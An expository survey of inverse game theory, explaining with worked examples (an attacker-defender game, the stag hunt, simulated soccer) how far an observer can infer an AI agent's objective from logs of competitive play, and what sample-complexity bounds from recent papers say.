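# Statistical limits on inferring an AI agent's objective from competitive play

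## What it means to infer an objective from competitive play

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer players' payoffs from their actions, whereas ordinary game theory takes the payoffs as known and predicts the actions. The inverse problem arises whenever someone can watch two competitors but cannot see their goals, and trained AI systems are a natural case. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions pricing algorithms that react to one another in a market, where an auditor may want to know each one's objective, and computer networks under attack, where attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

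Suppose an observer has a log of the actions two agents took over some number of competitive rounds, but not their payoffs. At least one of the agents is a trained system. The observer wants to know what that agent is optimising and how much confidence the log can justify in the answer. Here, "objective" means the quantity that the observer assumes the agent's behaviour maximises. The mathematics does not require the agent to represent that quantity internally.

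### Why an opponent makes the problem harder

When an agent acting alone keeps choosing one option over another, it presumably gets at least as much from the option it chooses. This inference no longer holds when the agent has an opponent. For example, in a simple game, an attacker picks one of two targets while a defender guards one of them. The left target is worth 2 to the attacker if unguarded, the right target is worth 1 if unguarded, and an attack on a guarded target earns nothing.

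| | Defender guards left | Defender guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker goes right | 1 | 0 |

This table is a payoff matrix, written Q. Each entry is what the row player, here the attacker, earns for a pair of actions, so the attacker wants it to be high. The game is zero-sum if the column player, here the defender, receives the negative of each entry. A strategy is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses its actions, such as "left one time in three".

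A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own. In this game the attacker goes left with probability 1/3 and the defender guards left with probability 2/3. Going left then earns the attacker 2 × 1/3 on average and going right earns 1 × 2/3, which is the same, so the attacker has no reason to change. The defender likewise gives up 2/3 whichever side it guards. (In an α-approximate equilibrium a player may have something to gain by changing, but never more than α.)

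The attacker goes for the less valuable target twice as often as the more valuable one because the defender usually guards the more valuable one. An observer who looked only at the attacker's choices would get its preferences backwards. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) says this difficulty arises because a player in a game cannot just maximise its own reward, but must also reason about what the others will do.

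Another problem is that a game can have more than one equilibrium, as *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) points out. Two hunters may each go for a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or for a hare, which either can catch alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The payoff function is the same in both cases but the behaviour is different, so the observer has to assume something about how the players settled on one equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) observes that every optimal way of behaving in a single-agent problem earns the same amount, whereas different equilibria of a game can be worth different amounts to the same player. Zero-sum games avoid this part of the problem because all their equilibria have the same value.

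### Noisy players and games with several steps

Nash equilibrium also asks for flawless players. A softer assumption is the quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, in which each player chooses better actions more often, given the other's strategy, without always choosing the best. Write μ for the row player's strategy and ν for the column player's. In the usual logit form,

μ(a) = exp(Q(a,·)ν / τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′,·)ν / τ)

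ν(b) = exp(−Q(·,b)ᵀμ / τ) / Σ exp(−Q(·,b′)ᵀμ / τ)

where each sum runs over all of that player's actions. The term Q(a,·)ν is the average payoff of action a against an opponent who plays ν. The number τ is the temperature, the amount of noise in the players' choices. (Liao and colleagues use its inverse, η = 1/τ.) Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the two extremes: as τ grows without limit the players choose uniformly at random, and as τ falls to zero they approach a Nash equilibrium. In the attacker's game a temperature of 1 has the attacker going left 52% of the time and the defender guarding left 64% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 the figures are 36% and 69%, already near the Nash values of 33% and 67%.

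The same formulas describe players who maximise their payoff plus τ times the entropy of their own strategy, where entropy measures how spread out the choices are. Developers often add such an entropy bonus when they train agents by reinforcement learning, to stabilise training and encourage exploration. This makes the QRE a more plausible model of a trained agent, although it does not show that any particular agent has reached one.

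Most competition of interest lasts more than one move. A Markov game is a game played over several steps, in which the joint actions both give rewards and move the game from one state to another. Suppose that a blocked attack sets off an alarm, and that the alarm halves the worth of both targets in the next round. The game now has two states, quiet and alarmed. A strategy that depends on the state goes by the name of a policy, and the payoff matrix becomes a reward function r(s, a, b), with one entry for each state and pair of actions. The attacker now has to weigh what an action earns at once against where it leads:

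Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. An observer who infers Q still has to subtract the discounted future value to recover r, which requires knowing how actions move the game between states. Inference is also limited by coverage, meaning how often the observed play visits each state and uses each action. If the players' choices never result in a blocked attack, the alarm never rings, and the log contains no data on how either player behaves when it does.

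### Answers that are sets, and how to measure their error

Many payoffs can fit the same behaviour, so much of the literature estimates the feasible payoff set, which contains all payoffs under which the observed strategies would be an equilibrium. Suppose the observer of the attacker's game knows that a guarded target is worth nothing to the attacker, but not what the left and right targets are worth when unguarded. Exact Nash play then implies only that left is worth twice as much as right. The pairs (2, 1), (200, 100) and (0, 0) all fit, as does (−2, −1), which would mean that the attacker prefers to be blocked.

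The usual measure of how far an estimated set is from the true one is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. If the true set allows some payoff to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 and the estimate allows anything between 0 and 0.7, the distance is 0.2. Measuring in both directions is necessary because an estimate that included every conceivable payoff would contain the true set, so the distance measured only from the true set to the estimate would be zero.

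Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to get within error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single probability, such as how often the attacker goes left, a standard inequality guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% probability after about 740 rounds. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many rounds, about 2,950. This growth in proportion to 1/ε² recurs throughout the subject. Showing that some method succeeds with a given number of observations establishes an upper bound on sample complexity, while a lower bound is a proof that no method can always succeed with fewer. When the two bounds agree up to constant factors, the rate is called "minimax-optimal", meaning that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

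### The inference in four steps

Nearly every method in this field goes through the same sequence, and a different error enters at each stage.

1. Record the actions. The error here is in what the log leaves out: states that play never reached and actions that nobody took. If a player was still changing its strategy during the recording, the log also mixes several strategies as though they were one.

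2. Estimate the strategies by counting. An attacker who went left in 522 of 1,000 rounds has an estimated probability of 0.522. This brings in sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Rare actions are the weak spot. An action with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 rounds, and its estimated probability is then zero.

3. Turn an equilibrium condition into equations or inequalities on the payoffs. Under Nash play, every action a player uses must earn the same on average against the opponent's strategy, and no unused action may earn more. Under a QRE, taking logarithms of the logit formula gives an exact equation for each pair of actions: Q(a,·)ν − Q(a′,·)ν = τ · log(μ(a)/μ(a′)). The error at this stage is misspecification, a mismatch between how the players choose and how the observer assumes they choose.

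4. Solve for the payoffs. If the equations leave several solutions, the observer must report a set or choose one by some outside rule, and the choice is then partly the observer's own. Even with a single solution, nearly redundant equations can magnify small errors in the estimated strategies into large errors in the payoffs.

Rare actions cause serious problems for inference under the QRE model because its equation uses the logarithm of each action's estimated probability, which is not finite when that estimate is zero. Virk and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every action has at least some fixed minimum probability.

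It helps to run the numbers once. Assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities, called features, with d unknown weights θ. In the attacker's game there are two features, "hit the left target unguarded" and "hit the right target unguarded", and the weights are what those hits are worth. Let the log have 1,000 rounds, with the attacker going left in 522 and the defender guarding left in 638, and let the observer assume a QRE with τ = 1. The step from frequencies to payoffs is then two linear equations in two unknowns:

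0.362 θ₁ − 0.638 θ₂ = log(0.522/0.478)

0.522 θ₁ − 0.478 θ₂ = log(0.638/0.362)

The solution is θ₁ ≈ 2.00 and θ₂ ≈ 0.99, almost exactly right. But in a second log of the same length from the same two players, the counts could easily have been 506 and 653, each about one standard error away from the first log's, and the solution would then be 2.52 and 1.30. A shift of about fifteen rounds in a thousand raises the first estimate by a quarter and the second by nearly a third, even in a game with two actions a side and a perfectly specified model. The ratio between the two targets barely changes, which suggests that some features of an objective are much easier to recover than others.

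### Three separate questions

Whether to believe such an answer depends on whether unlimited data would determine the payoff, if so, how much data is needed to estimate it closely, and whether the players choose the way the observer assumes. These three questions are easy to confuse.

A payoff is identified if the players' exact strategies determine it uniquely, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a set. More rounds of the same play cannot make a partially identified payoff identified, but play against an opponent who behaves differently might, because the agent's choices can then reveal preferences that the earlier play did not.

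Identification, however, is a yes-or-no property, so a payoff can be identified even when the data are too weak to estimate it usefully. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, give the example of a rival observed under three policies in which it takes some action with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. These count mathematically as three distinct environments, which can be enough to identify the payoff, even though they are almost identical in practice. Liu and Lin also study American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters they examined, so there was little chance to see how American behaves without it. Some payoff differences that depend on the rival were still formally identified, but the confidence interval for the best-measured of these was 52.7 units wide on a logit scale, while the whole range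 of observed behaviour spanned 8.9. Liu and Lin estimate that narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

The question of how the players choose is the most awkward for an observer of AI systems, because more data does not protect against a wrong answer. If the observer of the 1,000 rounds had assumed τ = 2 when the truth was 1, both weights would have come out doubled, at about 4 and 2, and a million further rounds would only have made the observer more confident in the doubled figures. The observer cannot detect the mistake from the log because, as Virk and colleagues show, QRE behaviour depends only on the ratio Q/τ, so careful players with little at stake and careless players with a lot at stake play identically. Not knowing τ is an identification problem if the observer admits it, and becomes a misspecification problem if the observer guesses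 wrongly.

Milder departures from the assumed model can also spoil the estimates. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) simulated firms competing over a network and tried to infer their payoffs from noisy observations that no single equilibrium could explain. A standard family of methods, based on inverse variational inequalities, returned degenerate estimates. Their alternative, which chooses the payoffs that minimise the total amount players could have gained by each deviating alone, stayed accurate on the same data.

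### From single agents to games, and from exact behaviour to samples

The modern form of the problem goes back to Ng and Russell (2000), who in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asked how to extract a reward function from the observed optimal behaviour of a single agent. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that it was very large. As a heuristic for choosing among these rewards, they preferred one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Most work over the next two decades followed that pattern, with different rules for choosing a reward.

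Waugh and colleagues extended the problem to games in 2011. They replaced optimality with regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best fixed action throughout. Their versions also count the gain from replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. They recovered a reward function, but their main aim was to predict behaviour, including behaviour in new games with the same features. In *Inverse Game Theory* (2016), Kuleshov and Schrijvers studied how hard the computation is. They worked with correlated equilibria, which generalise Nash equilibria by allowing a common signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate the players. Once the equilibrium is known, the condition that no player wants to deviate is a list of linear inequalities on the payoffs, which a computer can solve efficiently if it knows the structure of the game. Oddly, this makes explaining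 a Nash equilibrium computationally easier than finding one. If the structure is also unknown, the problem is in general NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects an efficient algorithm for all cases.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers took the equilibrium as given, though, and so did Lin and colleagues, who studied zero-sum Markov games and assumed that the observer sees both players' complete policies. Even with this information, the inferred rewards depended heavily on prior assumptions. In their simulated soccer test, an agent using rewards inferred from the weakest priors had no chance of winning, while the strongest priors gave rewards about as good as the true ones.

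What an observer can conclude from a finite sample became a central question with *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies the whole set of feasible rewards instead of picking one, and asks how errors in the estimated policy and the estimated environment dynamics affect that set. The resulting sample complexity does not depend on a rule for choosing among feasible rewards. The setting favors the observer, who studies a single agent, can query a simulator in any state, and can ask for the expert's choice there. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) objects that the feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output it, and that this approach treats every reward outside the set as equally wrong, however close it is to the boundary.

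Finite-sample results for inferring payoffs in games followed between 2024 and 2026. Freihaut and Ramponi (first version 2024) describe theirs as the first sample complexity results for inverse reinforcement learning with several agents, though earlier work had finite-sample guarantees for related quantities. A longer version of *Computational Rationalization* (2013) bounds the number of observations needed to estimate regrets. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) uses data on joint actions alone and proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of observations needed to recover the equilibria in which no player randomises. Quite different payoff matrices can share the same equilibria, so recovering the equilibria is not enough to recover the objective.

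The recent results differ mainly in the data they require and their assumptions about the players. Freihaut and Ramponi treat Markov games with any number of players, but still assume a simulator that can be queried anywhere, which an observer with only a log does not have. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) obtain the first minimax-optimal rates for the feasible payoff set under exact and approximate Nash play. They need only a list of action pairs, but their games last a single step. Liao and colleagues use observed actions to treat both one-shot and multi-step games, assuming that the players are in a QRE of known temperature and that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. Virk and colleagues don't require the temperature to be known, but assume that the overall size of the weights is.

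## How many payoffs fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer has unlimited data, and so knows both players' strategies exactly, and the players are in a Nash equilibrium. These assumptions remove sampling error and misspecification, but infinitely many payoffs still fit the players' behaviour, and some of them describe a quite different game.

### What exact Nash play leaves open

A constant payoff, such as zero for every outcome, always fits. The player cannot gain by changing strategy, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. Multiplying a payoff by a positive number also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, because it does not change which strategies earn more.

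Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the payoff weights to sum to 1, which excludes the all-zero payoff and fixes the scale. Constant payoffs can still meet this requirement, since equal weights may also sum to 1. In the attacker's game, exact play implies only that the left target is worth twice as much as the right, so the requirement leaves 2/3 and 1/3 as the only possible weights. But the requirement is partly an assumption about the attacker, because it rules out every pair of negative weights, including (−2, −1), which describes an attacker who prefers to be blocked.

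The observer also needed to know that a guarded target is worth nothing. Without that knowledge, a zero-sum payoff matrix with n actions per player has n² unknown entries. A player who mixes over all n actions must be indifferent between them, which gives n − 1 equations per player. With two actions each, there are four unknowns and two equations, so two numbers remain free: a constant added to every entry and a multiplier that can be positive or negative. With ten actions each, 100 unknowns and 18 equations leave 82 numbers free. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the shortage of equations to payoffs being defined for pairs of actions, whereas each player's strategy covers only that player's own actions.

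If the observer does not know that the game is zero-sum, even more payoffs fit the same behaviour. An attacker who receives a bonus of 50 whenever the defender guards left will behave exactly as before, since it cannot influence where the defender goes. For the same reason, the observer cannot detect any amount in the payoff that depends only on the opponent's action.

This is the favourable case, because both players use all their actions, and only used actions yield equations. In a pure equilibrium, where each player always takes the same action, the observer gets only inequalities. These compare the observed outcome only with outcomes that one player could have reached by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game with ten actions per player, they involve 19 of the 100 entries in the payoff matrix and leave the other 81 unconstrained.

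### Two hunters and three games

The stag hunt, which Freihaut and Ramponi use to illustrate the problem, shows how much those missing entries matter. Suppose that each hunter earns 3 if both hunt the stag, nothing for hunting it alone, and 1 for going after a hare. The observer sees both hunters go for the stag every time. Write R₁ and R₂ for the two hunters' payoffs, with the first hunter's action listed first. Everything the observer can conclude is then:

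R₁(stag, stag) ≥ R₁(hare, stag)

R₂(stag, stag) ≥ R₂(stag, hare)

Four of the eight payoffs appear in neither inequality. The table gives the true game and two others that satisfy both, with the first hunter's payoff listed first.

| Actions | True stag hunt | "Not both hare" | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Hare, stag | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
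| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In "not both hare", the hunters only need to avoid both hunting hare at the same time. It is therefore an equilibrium for one to hunt stag while the other hunts hare, although in the true game the lone stag hunter would get nothing and would do better to switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, hunting stag gives a hunter a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both hunted hare. So an observer who sees two hunters bring home a stag every day cannot tell whether they are cooperating or failing to cooperate.

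Freihaut and Ramponi prove that mistakes of this kind can cause losses about as large as the game allows. They build a multi-step stag hunt in which the players' first actions determine which of three states they end up in. Even if the observer knows the equilibrium and the dynamics exactly, and picks a feasible reward that is not constant, agents trained on that reward may settle into one of its new equilibria. In the true game, some player could then gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating. This is the same order as the total from earning a reward of 1 in every round, which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

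### A formula for the feasible rewards

For pure equilibria of Markov games, Freihaut and Ramponi also give an explicit recipe for feasible rewards. With a standing for the actions of all the players together, the reward of player i has the form

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ · E[Vᵢ(s′)] − Aᵢ(s, a) · D(s, a)

Vᵢ(s) is what state s is worth to player i, and the observer may choose these values freely. The second term subtracts the discounted value of the next state, so the immediate reward plus that discounted value equals Vᵢ(s). Aᵢ(s, a) is a penalty for deviating and can be any non-negative number. D(s, a) equals 1 when player i departs from the equilibrium and everyone else sticks to it, and 0 otherwise. Any choice of values and penalties gives a reward under which the observed play is an equilibrium. Setting them all to zero gives the all-zero reward again.

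Taken literally, though, the formula excludes some feasible payoffs. The one-shot stag hunt has no future rounds, so the first hunter's value is 3 and the penalty for switching to hare is 2, which correctly makes hare against stag worth 1. But when the other hunter goes for a hare, the penalty no longer applies, and the formula gives the first hunter 3 for either action. The true payoffs are 0 for stag and 1 for hare, so the formula leaves out the true game. Freihaut and Ramponi's definition of feasibility places no condition on payoffs when another player departs from the equilibrium, so to cover the whole feasible set, the last term must be free to take any value in those cases, positive or negative.

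### Why a single agent is easier

When a single agent chooses among ten actions, we learn that the action it picks is no worse for it than each of the other nine, so all ten payoffs appear in some inequality. If the same agent faces an opponent who also has ten actions but always plays the same one, the inequalities include only ten of the agent's hundred payoffs.

A second difficulty is that equilibria of the same game can differ in value. Any optimal policy of a single agent achieves the best possible total, but the stag hunt has one equilibrium worth 3 to each hunter and another worth 1. An observer watching hunters who had settled on hare would learn that hare is no worse than stag against a hare hunter, but not that both hunters could get 3 by hunting stag. For the same reason, a recovered reward can't be scored in the usual way, by comparing the value of the policy it produces with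 the value of the expert's policy. Freihaut and Ramponi instead measure how much any player could gain, in the true game, by deviating from the recovered policies.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if it supports every equilibrium of the true game, not just the one the observer saw. They write it with a strict inequality, which no game with a mixed equilibrium could satisfy, because a player who mixes is indifferent between its actions. With "at least as much" in place of "more", the definition can be applied to the stag hunt, which has a third equilibrium where each hunter goes for the stag one time in three. To support all three equilibria, a reward must make the advantage of stag over hare against a stag hunter exactly twice the advantage of hare over stag against a hare hunter. The true game meets this condition, with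 advantages of 2 and 1, but both of the rival games in the table fail it.

Even so, the stricter set does not determine which equilibrium the hunters prefer. Adding 10 to each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts hare leaves all three equilibria unchanged, but each hunter then gets 11 when both hunt hare and 3 when both hunt stag.

The larger problem is that hardly anyone could apply the stricter definition. Hunters who always go for the stag display one equilibrium, and the observer cannot work out the others without knowing the payoffs it is trying to infer. Freihaut and Ramponi add that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general-sum Markov games, so knowing the payoffs would not be enough.

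### Ways of picking one payoff

An observer who needs a single payoff has to make an assumption that goes beyond the data. A mild one is that the actions agents didn't take were strictly worse than the ones they took. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which concerns single agents, includes a rule of this kind to exclude rewards that make everything look equally good. The paper acknowledges that many rewards may remain. In the stag hunt, such a rule would remove "not both hare", where a player loses nothing by switching, but would keep the prisoner's dilemma. It would also be wrong about any agent that was indifferent but happened to favour one action.

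Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, select the incenter of the feasible set, which is roughly the point furthest from its boundaries. A small error in the inequalities is therefore unlikely to exclude it, but there is no particular reason for an agent's real objective to lie in the middle of the set.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that a few parameters determine the whole payoff table in a way the observer knows. In a congestion game, for example, drivers choose routes, and each driver's payoff is minus the total delay on the roads they use. The unknowns are the delays on each road for each number of cars, a far shorter list than the payoffs for every combination of routes. The observer can also pool evidence from different games. If some roads are closed on some days, each day is a different game with the same unknown delays, so the inequalities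 from all the days apply at once. If several solutions remain, the observer can choose one with few non-zero parameters or one that fits prior knowledge.

Inferring payoffs depends heavily on having the game's structure right, and the observer cannot always work out that structure from the play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring payoffs and structure together is hard by showing that a method for doing so could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true. Their construction has one player per variable, one extra player, and one game per clause. In each game the extra player is linked to one of the clause's three variables, but the observer does not know which. Choosing the link amounts to choosing which part of the clause is true. A player's preferences must be the same in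 every game, so the observer cannot treat x as true in one clause and false in another. Finding payoffs and links that explain all the games therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. The same games are easy if the observer knows the links. The result concerns the worst case, so small games with an uncertain structure may still be tractable.

**A Bayesian prior.** Lin and colleagues start from a probability distribution over rewards that encodes what the observer believes before seeing any play. They use a Gaussian, with a mean μ (the best guess at each reward) and a covariance matrix Σ (how the rewards relate to one another), and assume that each reward of interest has a unique equilibrium. Observed play then has probability 1 under rewards that fit it and 0 under all others. The best estimate is the feasible reward r that minimises

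½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

which is the feasible reward closest to the prior guess, with distances weighted by the covariance. Play decides which rewards are feasible, and the prior does all the choosing among them. If the observer's best guess were zero everywhere, the answer would be zero everywhere, because the all-zero reward satisfies every inequality.

Lin and colleagues tested this on an abstract soccer game. Two players move around a grid of four rows and five columns, and may exchange the ball if they land on the same square. The player with the ball can carry it into the goal or shoot, and a shot's chance of success depends on the player's position. The game has 800 states. The observer knows both policies and has to infer where the goals are and how likely a shot from each position is to succeed. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the inferred shot probabilities for three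 prior means and two covariance matrices.

| Best guess at the rewards | Treats all rewards as unrelated | Knows how rewards are related |
|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is worth 0.8 anywhere | 0.454 | 0.067 |
| Goals are somewhere along each end | 0.217 | 0.039 |
| Goals are in the correct squares | 0.206 | 0.026 |

The right-hand column shows results under the assumption that a shot's value depends only on where the shooter stands, and that all other actions in a given state are worth the same. With this information, the crudest guess about the rewards was three times as accurate as the best guess without it. When Lin and colleagues set the rate at which the ball changed hands to 40%, an agent using the crude guess and the right relations won 49.6% of decided games, against 37.6% for one that used knowledge of the goals but treated rewards as unrelated. The covariance matrix ties thousands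 of unknowns together, so it is in effect a softer version of Kuleshov and Schrijvers' known structure. However, both relations were true of the simulated game, and none of the six priors tied together rewards that differed, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mistaken structure would worsen the results.

The soccer game also shows that inference is less accurate when players leave some actions unused. When players rarely lose the ball by running with it, they have little reason to shoot from a distance. For example, if they lose it in 20% of encounters, a player can carry it through four encounters with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and will never take a shot with a 30% chance of success. The inferred shot probabilities were less accurate in such games because the play contained little information about shooting.

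**Maximum entropy.** *Computational Rationalization* is often listed with these rules, but it primarily selects a prediction of behaviour rather than a payoff. From all the joint strategies that would leave the players with no more regret than the observed play, whatever the weights on the known features, the observer chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. This choice has the best worst-case accuracy, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what the players actually do. The optimisation also attaches a set of weights to each possible deviation, such as "play hare whenever you would have played stag". These weights can be read as utilities, but because each deviation has its own set, they do not automatically add up to one objective that the agent might be pursuing. This is a serious limitation for inferring the objective, though it hardly matters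 for forecasting play.

### Reporting the whole set

Barbara and colleagues argue for estimating the entire feasible set and choosing payoffs from it later, because different uses call for different choices. An observer who then learns that a game is symmetric, for example, can apply that fact to the set without starting again. Kuleshov and Schrijvers make the related point that the range of payoffs that fit indicates how much confidence a model's assumptions deserve.

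*Reward Compatibility* objects that no algorithm can output an infinite set. Barbara and colleagues require their algorithm only to provide a test of whether any proposed pair of payoff matrices belongs to the set. When the strategies are known exactly, the test only checks a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can also find the largest and smallest values of any payoff difference across the set if the payoffs have known bounds.

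For an auditor, this way of reporting seems more honest because it separates what can be inferred from the play from what the observer has added. In the attacker's game, every feasible pair of weights makes left worth twice as much as right, but some pairs imply that the attacker wants to avoid the guard and others imply that it does not. In the stag hunt, if all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the difference between hunting stag together and hunting hares together can be anything from −2 to 2. The bounds alone allow that same range, so watching the hunters gives the observer no information about which of the two they prefer.

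## How much data Nash play requires

An observer with a finite log must estimate the players' strategies by counting how often they choose each action. This adds sampling error to the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. Barbara and colleagues worked out how many rounds are needed to control this error when the players are in a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. Their players minimise losses, so the signs below are the opposite of theirs.

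### The task and a simple procedure

Two players, each with n actions, use the same strategies, μ and ν, in every round and choose their actions independently. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The observer sees m pairs of actions and has to estimate the feasible payoff set to within a Hausdorff distance of ε. The distance between two payoff tables is the largest difference in any single entry. A method must achieve this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the players' strategies are.

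Barbara and colleagues analyse a very simple procedure. The observer counts how often each player took each action, treats the frequencies μ̂ and ν̂ as the players' strategies, and returns every payoff table for which those strategies would be an equilibrium. No method can do much better for approximate equilibria, or for exact ones under an extra assumption.

The error here is measured on the whole set of possible payoffs, so the observer can estimate the set accurately and still be far from knowing the agent's objective. Even a perfectly estimated set contains the zero payoff and every other constant one, and the tables with 1 in every entry and −1 in every entry are as far apart as two tables can be. When an inference is "accurate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence" in this sense, the inferred payoffs can still be more than 0.01 from the real ones.

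### Why exact play can be impossible to learn from

Suppose the defender guards the left target in every round. One attacker never goes left, while another goes left with a tiny probability π. Against this defender, an attacker earns L by going left and R by going right.

| Attacker's strategy | What exact Nash play implies |
|---|---|
| Never goes left | R ≥ L |
| Goes left with probability π, however small | R = L |

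The payoffs R = 1 and L = −1 are feasible for the attacker who never goes left. For the other attacker, the nearest feasible payoffs are R = L = 0. The two feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart on a scale from −1 to 1, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two attackers. If π is one in a million, a log of 1,000 rounds will almost certainly look the same for both.

A longer log does not solve this, because π could always be smaller still. Barbara and colleagues prove that any method with the required guarantee must, on average, watch the attacker who never goes left for at least

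log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − π))

rounds. This holds for every π between 0 and 1, and the expression grows without limit as π approaches zero, so no finite number of rounds is enough. It is odd that the difficulty arises with such simple behaviour. After a million attacks on the right, the observer still cannot rule out an attacker who goes left once in ten million rounds, and the whole shape of the feasible set depends on whether it does. The result holds for zero-sum and general-sum games alike.

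This happens because, in an exact equilibrium, every action a player uses must earn the maximum payoff, so an action played with probability 0.001 implies the same equation as one played with probability 0.5. This also makes the procedure fragile. If a trained agent goes right 999 times and left once because of leftover exploration, the procedure will assign left and right exactly the same value.

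### The rate when no action in use is too rare

Barbara and colleagues get a finite answer by assuming that every action a player uses has a probability of at least π_min, and that the observer knows π_min. Players may still have actions that they never use. The number of rounds required is then of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The simple procedure achieves this rate up to constants and logarithmic factors. The matching lower bound applies when ε is below 1/384.

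The part with π_min accounts for the data needed to find out which actions are in use. An action played with probability p is missing from a log of m rounds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which gives the following figures.

| Probability of the action | Rounds needed to see it at least once, with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An observer needs about 3/p rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that is played with probability p. Seeing every action in use takes longer. If each player uses ten actions and the rarest has a probability of 1%, about 600 rounds are enough to see all of both players' actions with 95% probability. Any action that appears is certainly in use, so the observer can only be unsure about actions that haven't appeared.

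The part with ε² comes from the need to estimate probabilities precisely, since each player's indifference depends on the opponent's probabilities. Suppose the column player loses 1 when the two players' actions match and gets nothing otherwise. It is indifferent between its actions when the row player mixes 50–50. If the row player instead uses its first action with probability 0.5 + 2ε, the column player is no longer indifferent, and any payoff table that would make it indifferent differs from the original by at least 2ε in some entry. The observer must therefore be able to distinguish these two row players. Telling a coin with a bias of 2ε from a fair one takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε².

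The number of rounds required depends on the number of actions, n, because the observer has n probabilities to estimate. Barbara and colleagues construct a family of more than 2^(n/5) strategies in which each action is slightly more or slightly less likely than 1/n. The strategies' feasible sets are all far enough apart that the observer has to identify which strategy generated the log. Fano's inequality, a standard result from information theory, then implies that identifying the strategy takes a number of rounds proportional to n/ε².

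To show that this many rounds are also enough, Barbara and colleagues take any table that fits the true strategies and adjust it to fit the estimated ones. In the attacker's game, with payoffs halved to fit the range, an attack on an unguarded target earns 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The defender guards left with probability 2/3, but suppose the estimate from the log is 0.70. Against that estimate, going left earns 0.30 and going right earns 0.35, so an attacker who used both would be making a mistake. Subtracting 0.05 from both entries in the "goes right" row makes both actions earn 0.30, and no entry changes by more than 0.05.

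In general, the repair lowers the expected payoff of every used action to that of the worst used action, and lowers the unused actions enough that they are no better than the used ones. It then shrinks the whole table slightly to keep every entry in the allowed range. No entry changes by more than four times the total error in the opponent's estimated probabilities. That total shrinks like √(n/m), so reaching an error of ε takes about n/ε² rounds. Applying the same repair from the estimated strategies to the true ones bounds the other direction of the Hausdorff distance.

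A zero-sum game needs more care, because a single table has to fit both players' strategies, and a repair for the attacker's strategy might make the table no longer fit the defender's. Barbara and colleagues avoid this by replacing one strategy at a time. When only the defender's strategy changes, the repair subtracts a constant from each row of the table. This lowers the average value of all the defender's options by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they compare. A second repair then subtracts constants from columns to account for the change in the attacker's strategy. Using two steps weakens the result by only a constant factor.

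The rate is therefore the same whether or not the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, even though this knowledge rules out many payoffs. The zero-sum case still needs its own analysis, because the observer can't just estimate the general-sum set and pick out the zero-sum games. Keeping only the exactly zero-sum pairs of payoff tables may leave too few or none, and also keeping the nearly zero-sum pairs may leave too many.

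"Matching" bounds can also be very far apart in absolute terms. For a general-sum game with two actions per player, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on the number of rounds needed for precision is about 10, while the explicit formula in the proof of the upper bound gives about 3 million. Much of that gap arises because the proof covers any number of actions and is loose for two. Combining the factor of four from the repair argument with the standard inequality for a single probability shows that about 14,000 rounds are enough once every used action has appeared. The formula is a good guide to how the requirement grows, but not to whether a particular log is long enough.

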